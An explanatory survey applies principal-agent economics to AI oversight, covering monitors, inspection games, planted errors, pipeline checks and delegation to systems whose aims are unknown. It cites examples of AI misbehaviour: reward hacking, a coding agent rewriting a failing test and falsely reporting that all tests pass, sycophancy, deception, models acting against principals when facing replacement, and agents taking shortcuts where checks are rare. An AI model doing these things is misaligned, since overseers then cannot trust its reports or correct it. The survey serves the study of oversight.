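# Overseeing AI systems when checking their behaviour is costly

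## Delegating work to an AI system that is costly to check

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting good work from someone whose work one cannot fully observe. A principal gives a task to an agent, whose interests or understanding may differ from the principal's, and learns only part of what the agent did. Economists developed the theory for people and firms. Stephen Ross described agency in 1973 as one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction, citing employer and employee, and the state and the governed, as examples. The same structure appears when a person, firm or public body gives work to an AI system. The AI system is the agent, and the person or other AI system that checks its work for the principal is the overseer. Checking takes time, money or skill that the overseer has to ration, a condition known as costly verification.

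Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) discusses two forms of the problem. In hidden action, also called moral hazard, the agent does something that the principal does not observe. In hidden information, also called adverse selection, the agent knows something that the principal does not, about the task or about itself. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also lists non-verifiability, where the principal may see what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator.

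*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine to illustrate hidden action. The owner receives $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. The miner's chance of finding gold is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he shirks. The owner sees the result but not the effort. Under a flat wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold is enough to make the miner work hard. The owner's expected profit then rises to about $1,433, which is the $1,500 that hard work yields on average minus the expected bonus.

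*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of what delegation costs, defining agency cost as the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or will pay compensation if it does. Residual loss is the money the principal still loses, after sensible monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. For an AI tool that writes software, monitoring covers the reviewers' hours and any limit on which files the tool may touch. The tool has no money of its own, so its developer pays for bonding, perhaps through a warranty. The residual loss is the cost of the faults that still get through. A principal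 who wants the lowest total cost will usually accept some faults, because past a certain point another hour of checking costs more than it saves.

### A coding agent and its reviewers

Suppose a firm uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits changes to the firm's software. The agent submits 1,000 changes a day, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check each change. Checking them all would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 people. The firm checks a random 5% instead, which takes 25 hours. On average, this sample of 50 includes one faulty change, and the other 19 enter the product. On about 35% of days, the sample includes none. If reviewers sometimes missed faults in the changes they checked, even more would enter the product.

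Random checking takes 25 hours per fault found, whether the firm checks 5% of the changes or all of them. Sampling therefore saves time only by finding fewer faults. It also gives weak protection against a rare, serious fault. If a single change that day opens a security hole, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

To find more faults in the same hours, the firm needs some indication of where to look. One source is a monitor, an AI system that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it along with the finished change. If a monitor picked out 50 changes that contained 15 of the 20 faults, the firm would find 15 faults instead of one in the same 25 hours.

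The gain depends on what the monitor can see. Rauba and colleagues point out that an AI agent works from a limited stretch of text that its supervisor may never have read, and that it often composes its explanation for a decision afterwards. No one can simply read the reasons for a decision off the millions of numbers inside the model, either. The monitor is also an agent that someone has to check. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors share the risks of the systems they monitor.

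### How an AI system differs from an employee

The gold-mine bonus works because the miner already wants money when he takes the job. An AI system needs no wage, and its developer instead sets its rewards in training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. The developer typically trains a second model to predict those choices, then trains the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The difficulty of checking already matters at this stage, because a rater short of time or expertise will sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and training then reinforces it.

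Any kind of score can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a system learned to play a boat-racing video game in which it scored points for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting the targets and never finished the race.

Kolt argues that this difference in where rewards come from weakens the usual remedies. Performance pay, fines and damage to reputation have no obvious counterpart for a system already in use. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix. A developer could in principle build a system that cares about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

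An AI system's aims may differ from those of its principal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this is likely to change as agents come to act for many different parties. Rauba and colleagues think conflicts of interest already exist, and cite simulations in which AI models facing replacement acted against the people they worked for. These simulations show that such behaviour is possible under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in ordinary work. It is also unclear whether incentive models apply to AI systems at all.

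A more immediate difference is that an AI system can produce far more work than people can check. A reviewer can check 16 of the coding agent's 1,000 changes in eight hours. A firm can double the agent's output the same afternoon by running a second copy, but doubling the number of competent reviewers takes months. Copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so ten copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across hundreds of changes, whereas ten engineers tend to make different ones. Once an overseer finds one instance of a repeated mistake, though, they can search for the rest.

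### Why no written objective is complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward errors like the one in the boat race are routine and largely unavoidable. They compare a reward function, the rule that scores what a system does, with a contract. A complete contingent contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and align the agent with the principal perfectly. In practice, people cannot write one because they fail to foresee some circumstances, and describing the rest takes effort. Courts cannot verify certain facts at reasonable cost, and sometimes the parties prefer to leave a point open until they know more. Similarly, designers of AI systems overlook side effects, run out of engineering time, lack a technique for teaching some goals, or plan to revise the reward later.

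Incomplete contracts between people still work because courts and custom supply many of the terms that the text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since its reward function does not mention vases. A human mover walks around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that her employer may charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not solve the robot's problem, because the vase would not matter if the boxes held urgent medical equipment.

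Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. Kolt notes that their analysis predates current methods of building AI agents. A model trained on a vast body of human writing has at least encountered the convention that movers do not break vases, and it can probably fill many gaps that the robot in their 2018 analysis could not. But a human mover also faces consequences for mistakes, and it is unclear what would serve the same purpose for a machine.

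The economists Holmström and Milgrom argued that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, a developer that rewards a coding agent for speed and passed tests may get code that engineers can't maintain. The developer may do better to weaken the reward for speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

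### Three failures of oversight

Checking can fail because the AI system misleads the overseer. For example, the coding agent may rewrite a test that its change would have failed, then report that all tests pass. The reviewer reads the report and approves the change. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two such tendencies in language models: sycophancy, which is giving the answer an evaluator would like instead of a better one, and deception, which is inducing false beliefs. A developer can unintentionally produce sycophancy by training a model on evaluators' approval.

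An overseer may instead have the evidence and ignore it. Suppose the monitor flags 200 changes in a day, which would take 100 hours to review. A reviewer near the end of a shift approves the last 40 unread, including one that the monitor had described correctly. More monitoring would only lengthen the queue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* leaves open how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate.

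The third failure is that the agent pursues ends the principal did not intend, as in the boat race. Developers can fail their principals in this way too. Kolt gives the example of an agent that uses a customer's confidential information for personalised marketing, which its developer built it to do but the customer never asked for.

These failures often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A reviewer who believes false reports needs better evidence, and one who approves flagged changes unread needs time or the authority to stop the work. These remedies help little if the objective is wrong, because the agent will keep producing bad changes. LaCroix adds that even when principal and agent want the same thing, a gap in information can lead the agent to do something the principal would have refused.

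### From the public to the sub-agent

A firm and its coding agent form one link in a longer chain.

| Principal | Agent | What the principal cannot cheaply see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A regulator | How thoroughly it inspects developers |
| The regulator | A developer of AI systems | What the developer's own tests found before release |
| The developer | An AI system | How the system will behave outside its tests |
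| The AI system | Sub-agents to which it hands parts of the task | What they read, tried and left out of their reports |

The developer answers to the regulator as an agent and directs the AI system as a principal. The AI system is in turn the principal of its sub-agents. Rauba and colleagues apply the economic theory to that last link, where a supervising model assigns subtasks and combines the results. Jensen and Meckling had already observed that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since managers also depend on subordinates they cannot perfectly control.

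Information about problems can be lost at each step of the chain. If each of the four agents passes on nine in ten of the problems it knows about, the public hears of about two-thirds of those that began with a sub-agent. Authority can also change as it is passed down. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that a sub-agent may never receive more authority than the agent that appointed it. According to Kolt, common law generally lets an agent appoint sub-agents only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent released in 2023, could already create sub-agents. Kolt asks whether such sub-agents should report only to the system that created them or also to the person at the top, and finds that existing law offers only partial guidance.

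Users and client firms are also principals, and many companies that sell AI agents build them on another supplier's models, as Gabison and Xian describe. When harm occurs, each party can blame the next. Under the American law they examine, a principal that fails to take reasonable care in supervising its agents can be liable for the harm, so a firm may be liable for changes it lacked the resources to read. The principals may also want different things. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where software trained on biased arrest records can serve a police force while the communities most affected by the software have the least power to correct it.

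### What the evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how often an overseer must check an agent that responds to penalties, but not whether an AI system responds that way. Experiments can isolate a cause, but only under conditions the researchers chose. Studies of people supervising AI systems measure what reviewers catch and miss, though volunteers on a short task may behave differently from staff who have done it for years. An incident, such as the July 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory but gives almost no indication of how often.

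## Models of how often to check and how to pay the checker

An overseer who can check only some of an agent's work can still discourage bad work if the agent loses enough when caught. Gary Becker set out the calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares his gain from the offence with the penalty multiplied by his chance of being caught. If he would gain $1 and the penalty is $4, he does better to obey when that chance exceeds 25%. A penalty of $8 lowers that threshold to 12.5%. Raising a fine costs an authority little and catching people costs a lot, so the calculation favours heavy penalties and few checks.

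In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a borrower knows what his business earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If each possible report must be either always audited or never audited, the cheapest arrangement is an ordinary debt. The borrower owes $100, for example, and the lender audits only when the borrower says he can't pay, then takes whatever the audit finds. The borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming he can't pay, and the lender spends nothing on audits when the debt is paid. But the scheme depends on the lender's promise to audit. Borrowers who expect an audit report honestly, so each audit only confirms what the borrower said, and the lender would like to stop paying for them.

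The debt contract saves money because the lender audits only when the borrower makes the self-serving report that the business did badly, which is fairly rare. An AI system's self-serving report is that it has finished the work correctly, and it usually reports this, so auditing only those reports would save very little.

### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the offender faces a fixed chance of detection. In an inspection game, the overseer also makes a choice, and checks only if checking is worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds such a game between two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to send each answer for a closer check. The paper uses "incentive" in a narrow sense. A reward gives a model an incentive to behave in a certain way if training on that reward makes the behaviour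 more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward for a good answer, or for any answer that escapes an audit | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward when an audit exposes a bad answer | −3 |
| Ω | Extra benefit the solver gets from a bad answer | 1 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a bad answer | 10 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for every audit | 1 |
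| r_fp | Auditor's further cost for auditing a good answer (a false positive) | 2 |

The extra benefit Ω stands for whatever ordinary training has taught the solver to favour, such as a confident guess that raters prefer to an admission of doubt. In the basic version, audits are always correct.

With the example values, a good answer earns the solver 1. A bad answer earns 2 if the auditor lets it pass and −2 if the auditor checks it. If all answers are good and the auditor never checks, the solver does better by switching to bad answers. The auditor then gains 9 from each check and starts checking everything, which makes good answers the better choice again. Once the solver returns to good answers, each check finds nothing and lowers the auditor's payoff by 3, so the auditor stops checking and the cycle repeats.

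In an equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. The cycle rules out any equilibrium in which each party always does the same thing. The remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the solver gives a good answer with some probability p and the auditor checks with some probability a. A party will mix two options only if both give it the same expected payoff, and this condition determines the two probabilities.

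For the solver, a good answer earns r_A regardless of the audit. A bad answer earns Ω + (1 − a) × r_A + a × r_M on average. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of a good answer:

a × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

This is zero when a = Ω / (r_A − r_M), which is Becker's calculation again, with Ω as the gain and r_A − r_M as the penalty.

For the auditor, leaving an answer alone earns zero. Checking it earns, on average:

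(1 − p) × r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit

This is zero when p = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp). The example values give p = 9/12 (75%) and a = 1/4 (25%). The result holds as long as Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and the value of a catch to the auditor, r_catch, is greater than r_audit.

The solver's probability of giving a good answer depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the auditor's probability of checking depends only on the solver's rewards. A harsher penalty for the solver therefore reduces auditing without improving the answers. If r_M falls from −3 to −7, the audit rate halves to 12.5%, and the share of good answers stays at 75%. The solver behaves better at first, but the auditor then finds fewer faults and audits less, until giving bad answers is worthwhile again. The auditor breaks even only when a quarter of the answers are bad, whatever the solver's penalty.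 The overseer ends up slightly worse off in one respect, since uncaught bad answers rise from 18.75% to about 21.9% of all answers.

Improving behaviour requires changing the auditor's rewards. In the example, removing the auditor's penalty for false positives raises good answers to 90%, and increasing its reward for a catch from 10 to 22 raises them to 87.5%. The audit rate stays at 25% in both cases. But an auditor that faces no penalty for false positives has little reason to be selective. The basic model does not capture this problem because it assumes that every audit ends in a correct verdict.

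Adding more auditors creates new problems. Agarwal and colleagues consider a rule that triggers the closer check when a set number of critics flag an answer. Under this rule, each critic may leave the work to the others or copy another's mistaken flag.

### Committing to an audit rate

The result changes if the overseer can commit to an audit rate in advance. In the example, raising the rate by one percentage point, to a fixed 26%, makes a good answer always the better choice, so the solver never gives a bad one. With the harsher penalty, 13% is enough. With commitment, heavy penalties can replace frequent checks, as Becker concluded, because the overseer no longer responds to the solver's improvement by checking less.

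The commitment to audit is hard to keep because, once every answer is good, each audit costs the auditor 3 and finds nothing. The auditor is then tempted to skip audits, as the lender is in Townsend's model. The principal has to pay for each audit regardless of what it finds, since an auditor paid only for catching bad answers would earn nothing. A software auditor may be easier to hold to a rule than a person, because a developer can write the random selection into the program, but the developer can also change the setting when budgets tighten.

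If audits sometimes reject good answers, a very large penalty may also make refusing the task the solver's best option.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixed equilibrium generally isn't stable, so two models in training need not settle there. They propose changing the rewards as training goes on. Because models adjust gradually, this could hold the pair near the state the principal wants, with good answers and few audits.

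### Training a solver and an auditor together

To test this proposal, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small coding model, on programming problems, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the code, and either wrote one test that it predicted the code would fail or abstained. The researchers then ran the code against the benchmark's own tests to check whether it was correct.

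Each outcome had a score reflecting how much a principal should value it. A correct solution that the auditor left alone scored 1, a bug that the auditor caught 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught bug −1. The rewards used in training were separate from these scores. A controller program chose one of eight reward settings, trained the solver and then the auditor under that setting, and measured the resulting score on held-out problems. This cycle ran 80 times. The controller chose settings by Thompson sampling, which favours those with good results so far but keeps trying those whose results are still uncertain.

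The researchers compared this system with three others. The first trained the solver alone for the same total number of training steps. The second trained both models under a fixed reward for correctness. The third used the fixed default setting on which the controller's library was based. The main measure was the hallucination rate, defined here as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong solution.

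| System | Hallucination rate after training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

All four started near 62%. The changing rewards cut the rate by 52% relative to the best of the others. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the rate with the changing rewards was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% with the fixed reward for correctness.

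A solver that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero, so part of the improvement could come from answering less. Abstention doesn't explain all of it, because the trained solver was also right more often when it did answer. But on LiveCodeBench it abstained so much that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on the fixed reward for correctness. It also did worse there than the untrained model by the researchers' own scoring of outcomes. They attribute this to a balance between answering and abstaining that suited the training problems but not the new ones. That balance is easy to upset, as in a side experiment where a lone solver rewarded for abstaining learned to abstain almost always.

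Each system had a single training run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from luck. By the end, the controller rated the default setting among the best in its library, yet the system that used only that setting scored below zero throughout. The order in which training applies the settings may explain this, as the researchers' account implies, or one run may have been lucky. The experiment also didn't test whether behaviour and audit rates match the equilibrium formulas. Programming suits the method unusually well, because a computer can determine whether the solver or the auditor was right.

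### Paying a person to check accurate work

When a person does the checking, their incentive to check carefully depends on how they are paid. As an AI system gets better, a reviewer has less reason to look for its mistakes, and keeping the reviewer attentive costs more. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. Checking an item takes effort that the reviewer values at $5, and for simplicity it always finds an error if there is one. If the AI system errs on one item in ten, checking changes the result one time in ten. The reviewer will check only if a tenth of the bonus is worth at least $5, so the bonus must be at least $50. In general:

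payment ≥ effort cost / error rate

The bonus has to be $500 at an error rate of 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. The firm pays it on almost every item, because almost every item is correct whether or not the reviewer checks it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond this simple bonus to any payment that depends on which of the reviewer's final answers are correct, including rules that check a random sample or reward agreement with other reviewers. No such payment keeps the cost bounded as the error rate falls towards zero. Spot checks on ordinary items don't help, because a reviewer who approves everything passes nearly all of them.

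How fast the cost must rise as errors become rarer depends on the payment rule. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the minimum cost grows with 1 divided by the error rate, as in the example. For more complicated rules and a reviewer indifferent to risk, Yin and colleagues prove only that the minimum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1 divided by the error rate rises a hundredfold, while its logarithm doubles. A rule that comes close to this lower bound may or may not exist.

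The proof also assumes that payments can't be negative. A firm that could fine a reviewer $500 for each missed error would get the same effort at little cost, as in Becker's calculation, but it would struggle to collect such fines from an employee. The result covers only pay based on final accuracy, so it doesn't apply to a reward for each genuine AI error that the reviewer corrects. At a 1% error rate, $500 per correction would cost the firm $5 an item on average. But the reviewer's income would depend on how often the AI system failed, and the firm would have to verify every claimed correction.

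Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research for managers written with the help of generative AI, lists three ways a firm might respond: delay using the better system, go without human checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged. The summary also suggests looking for AI systems whose weak spots are predictable. Reviewers can then check only those spots, which raises the error rate used in the formula. If all the errors in a system with a 1% error rate fall within a known tenth of its work, the rate there is 10%, and the bonus falls from $500 to $50.

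### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a random fraction of items, the firm already knows the correct answer and deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI output. It pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects the error. The reviewer can't tell which items carry the bonus, so they have a financial reason to check every item carefully, however accurate the AI system is.

They illustrate this with a simple case in which the reviewer's catch rate equals the effort spent, measured from 0 to 1, and the cost of effort is half its square. A reviewer indifferent to risk does best by setting effort equal to the planting rate multiplied by the bonus for each planted error caught. Planting errors in 5% of items with a bonus of 16 therefore produces a catch rate of 80%. The bonus averages 0.64 per item, even if the AI system becomes ten times more accurate. A bonus for final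 accuracy would need to be 80 per item to achieve the same catch rate at an AI error rate of 1%, and 800 at 0.1%.

Besides paying the bonus, a firm that plants errors has to make them, know the right answers and pay for reviews that produce no useful work. If it plants one item in five, it needs 25 reviews for every 20 real ones. In software, someone also has to make sure that the planted faults never reach the product. The best planting rate can be quite high. In the same simple case, with a bonus of 4, a fixed payment of 1 per item and a negligible cost of making each error, Yin and colleagues' formula for estimating an average from reviewed data gives a rate of about 20%.

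A firm that can set the bonus would plant fewer errors and pay more for each one caught. Halving the planting rate and doubling the bonus wastes fewer reviews while leaving effort and the average payment unchanged. At the extreme, the firm would offer a huge prize for an error that reviewers almost never see. Real reviewers would probably lose interest long before that, because they dislike gambling with their income or stop believing in the prize.

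The method also depends on planted errors looking like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct AI outputs, reusing past mistakes that reviewers had corrected, or mixing the two. They argue that a reviewer would generally have to check an item to discover that it was planted. This argument is most convincing for the reused mistakes. If the planted errors are cruder than natural ones, reviewers will spot them at a glance and earn the bonus while still missing subtle errors.

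Yin and colleagues tested the design in a simulation using survey and protein data. The design reached the same statistical precision for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The simulation assumed that reviewers' effort follows the model's formula, so the savings could differ if people behave otherwise.

Planted errors could also give the auditor in the inspection game a reason to keep checking, which it can't otherwise commit to doing. The auditor breaks even when a quarter of the answers are bad, so if the principal planted that many, the auditor would keep checking even if the solver never gave a bad answer. Planting so many errors would be wasteful, but raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 100 lowers the break-even share to about 3%.

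### Contracts with inspections and second opinions

A principal who pays the agent directly can choose between paying more and inspecting more. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) gives an example in which success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can do nothing and succeed one time in ten, make a modest effort costing 0.1 and succeed half the time, or make a full effort costing 0.35 and always succeed. The principal can pay 0.1 to check whether the agent made the full effort, and can withhold payment if he did not.

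Without inspection, the principal must pay 0.5 for a success, because the agent would prefer the modest effort to full effort if the reward were smaller. The profit is then 0.5. If the principal always inspects, the pay can fall to 0.35, just enough to cover the effort, and the profit rises to 0.55. Random inspection is more profitable. Ezra and colleagues inspect three times in seven, keep the pay at 0.35 and calculate a profit of about 0.61. But an agent who does nothing can then expect 0.02 from lucky successes that escape inspection, while full effort leaves him with zero. Inspecting one time in three and paying 0.375 removes this incentive to do nothing, and the profit is about 0.59.

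*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies companies that can save money by skipping a safety step. A company loses its payment if an inspector finds that it skipped the step, or if harm occurs. Suppose the payment is $100, the step costs $10, and skipping it causes harm 2% of the time. Without inspections, skipping the step costs the company $2 on average and saves it $10. An inspection rate of about 8.2% makes the safe choice worthwhile, and if the payment rises to $200, about 3.1% is enough. Inspection matters most when harm is rare, because the company is then unlikely to lose its payment by causing harm.

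When inspections become more expensive, under the best contract in this model the principal pays the company more and inspects it less. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the pay rises again, but the inspection rate can rise or fall because higher pay gives the company more to lose. Fallah and Jordan also consider a principal with too few inspectors for all its agents. In their case study, the agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the principal may leave many of the expensive ones uninspected. An agent can therefore gain by making itself expensive to inspect, and AI developers might do the same if a regulator sent its inspectors wherever inspection is cheapest.

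Sometimes an inspection reveals only the quality of the result, and the principal has to infer the effort. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of a firm that buys AI-written code and can't see which model the supplier used. Compiling the code gives a nearly free but crude signal of its quality, while paying a programmer to review it gives a more informative one.

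Paying for this second opinion can use up the principal's entire gain. In one of their cases, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while lazy work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal is the same for both, and a review costs 1. Without a review, the agent has no reason to work. With one, the principal pays 1 for the work and 1 for the review, which leaves nothing. If the two could trust each other, the project would produce a surplus of 1.

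Random reviews seem to solve this, but the benefit comes entirely from turning the agent's pay into a lottery. If the principal reviews half the time and pays 2 whenever the review finds good work, her profit is 0.5. If she reviews one time in ten and pays 10, it is 0.9. Each cut in the review rate raises the profit further, so there is no best contract, and the agent ends up working for an enormous payment that he'll almost never receive. Garbuz and colleagues restore an equilibrium by either barring the principal from committing to review probabilities or requiring that reviewed work never earn more than unreviewed work. Under the second restriction, the principal's best profit in this example is zero again.

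A principal can sometimes influence which model an agent uses without seeing the agent's choice. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent receives a share of the value of its output and secretly chooses a model and how much text that model may generate. Above a certain share, the agent switches from the cheaper model to the better one. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, the calculated switching point was 37% of the value. For another pair of models it exceeded 100%, so no share would have made the agent switch. Sreenivas and Larson set the models' prices themselves, and their main analysis assumes that the principal can measure quality at no cost.

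### Where to check in a pipeline

AI systems often work in sequence, with one writing code, another reviewing it and others testing it. *Minimal Oversight (Azevedo, 2026)* examines how to divide a limited amount of checking among such stages. Later corrections can hide earlier faults, a problem Azevedo calls masking. In his example, a system produces correct work 66.7% of the time and a corrector catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the work is correct when it leaves the stage. A manager who sees only the 90% figure may conclude that the first system deserves more authority. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave systems 36% more authority than their own performance justified.

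Masking also weakens deterrence. If a later stage quietly repairs a bad answer and the result counts as a success, the system that gave the bad answer receives the reward for a good one. In the inspection game this would make r_M equal to r_A, so no audit rate would discourage bad answers. Azevedo proposes recording results both before and after correction, and granting independence based on the results before correction.

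Review capacity also limits how accurate the finished work can be. Suppose a system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors, and the firm needs 80% of the finished work to be correct. The firm must then review at least 85% of the output, according to Azevedo's formula. Reviewing all of it would yield about 84%, so the firm could not reach 90% without a better system or better reviewers.

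Azevedo generally recommends correcting early stages first, because a fault there spreads to everything that depends on it. In a simulated software pipeline, removing the correction at the review stage lowered quality in three later branches. When several branches share a source, checking only the point where they rejoin can miss the danger of that source failing. In such a layout, average quality barely changed, but quality at the final stage fell by 29% when the shared source failed.

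These tests mostly confirm that the formulas match a simulator built on the same assumptions. They include a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items but no live system. The simulated agents also don't adapt to being checked, although such adaptation is central to the inspection game. A system that learned which stages are checked most might take its shortcuts in the others.

A firm that didn't record how accurate a system's work was before correction could estimate it from the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and 90% of the finished work is correct, about 66.7% of the original work was correct. This estimate depends on planted errors being as easy to catch as natural ones. If reviewers catch only 50% of the natural errors, 80% of the original work was correct, and the firm has underestimated the system's accuracy.

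## Models of delegation when the system's aims are unknown

The overseer in the inspection game can work out how often to check because it knows what the solver gains from a bad answer. Overseers of real AI systems often don't know this. Economists have begun to study how much freedom and information to give a system whose aims are unknown. In their models, an aim is a payoff, a number that the system acts to maximise, whether or not it has anything like desires.

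### Advice from a biased expert

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an expert whose interests differ from the listener's can pass on only rough information, even when both know about the difference. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the expert gives up nothing to send a message and the listener can't verify it.

Suppose an AI system advises a firm on how much to spend on a project. The right amount in millions of dollars, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the system knows θ. It prefers that the firm spend θ + 0.1, so it has a bias of 0.1. The firm's loss is the square of its error, so overspending by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01.

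If the firm believed every figure, the system would add 0.1. A firm that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the system would then add more. The system stops gaining from exaggeration only when the reports are so coarse that the next higher one would make the firm spend too much even for the system. The most informative arrangement here has two reports, "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The firm spends 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. When θ is exactly 0.3, the system prefers 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it gains nothing by switching reports. The firm's average loss is about 0.031. Without advice, it would spend 0.5 and lose about 0.083 on average. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the reports carry no information.

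The firm would do better to let the system spend the money. The system would overspend by 0.1 every time, which gives a loss of 0.01. A spending limit of 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.0087. The limit changes spending only when θ is above 0.8, and 0.9 is then the best single guess.

Bengt Holmström's delegation problem is to choose the best set of permitted actions. The firm wouldn't do better by asking the system for detailed reports. If it promised a spending level for every possible report, the system would send whichever report led to the level it liked best, so the firm could just as well offer a list of permitted levels. In this example, the best spending limit is 1 minus the bias. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the firm does best to ignore the system and always spend 0.5.

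### Limiting what the system knows

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a decision-maker who doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or to do as much harm as possible. In their example, a hospital knows what share of patients needs a treatment, and can give the system further attributes of each patient, such as diet or heart rhythm. The hospital knows how common each attribute is but not how these attributes relate to need for the treatment. The system reports that relationship, and the hospital treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. A hostile system can lie, but the hospital will catch it if its report contradicts the hospital's existing data.

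Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. A correct treatment is worth 1, an unnecessary one −1, and no treatment zero. Without the system, the hospital treats nobody and scores zero. The hospital then gives the system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this honestly, and the hospital scores an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the data. The hospital treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and scores −0.6.

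The hospital can limit this harm by revealing only attributes that pick out a small group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a hostile system can get at most that 1% treated unnecessarily. To get the 99% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which contradicts the 25% figure. This restriction also limits the benefit, because an honest system can help only 1% of patients.

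When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, letting the system influence more patients improves the best case and worsens the worst case at the same rate. A hospital that simply weighs one case against the other will therefore reveal either enough for perfect targeting or nothing. The trade-off is worse when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half, because the system then has more ways to lie. If half need treatment, it can get either the 1% or the 99% treated.

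Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital limit how predictive the attributes are. If at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital gives both cases substantial weight, the best attributes identify some patients who definitely need it and do not distinguish among the rest.

The main advantage of these limits is that they hold whatever the system's aims are. But they are derived by assuming an opponent that knows the truth and wants the exact opposite of what the hospital wants, so they may be too cautious for a system with a mild bias. The system in the model also only gives advice, whereas a coding agent has to read much of a firm's software to do its job and can act on what it learns.

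### Tests that look like real work

A principal could instead try to find out what the system's aims are. In 2024, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen proposed giving a system many tasks without revealing which are tests. As Fudenberg and Liang describe the result, the principal can do as well as with an aligned system if the tested system has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests. Imperfect recall here means that the system can't remember earlier tasks, so it can't count the tests and wait for them to end. A developer can often arrange this by starting each task from the same saved state.

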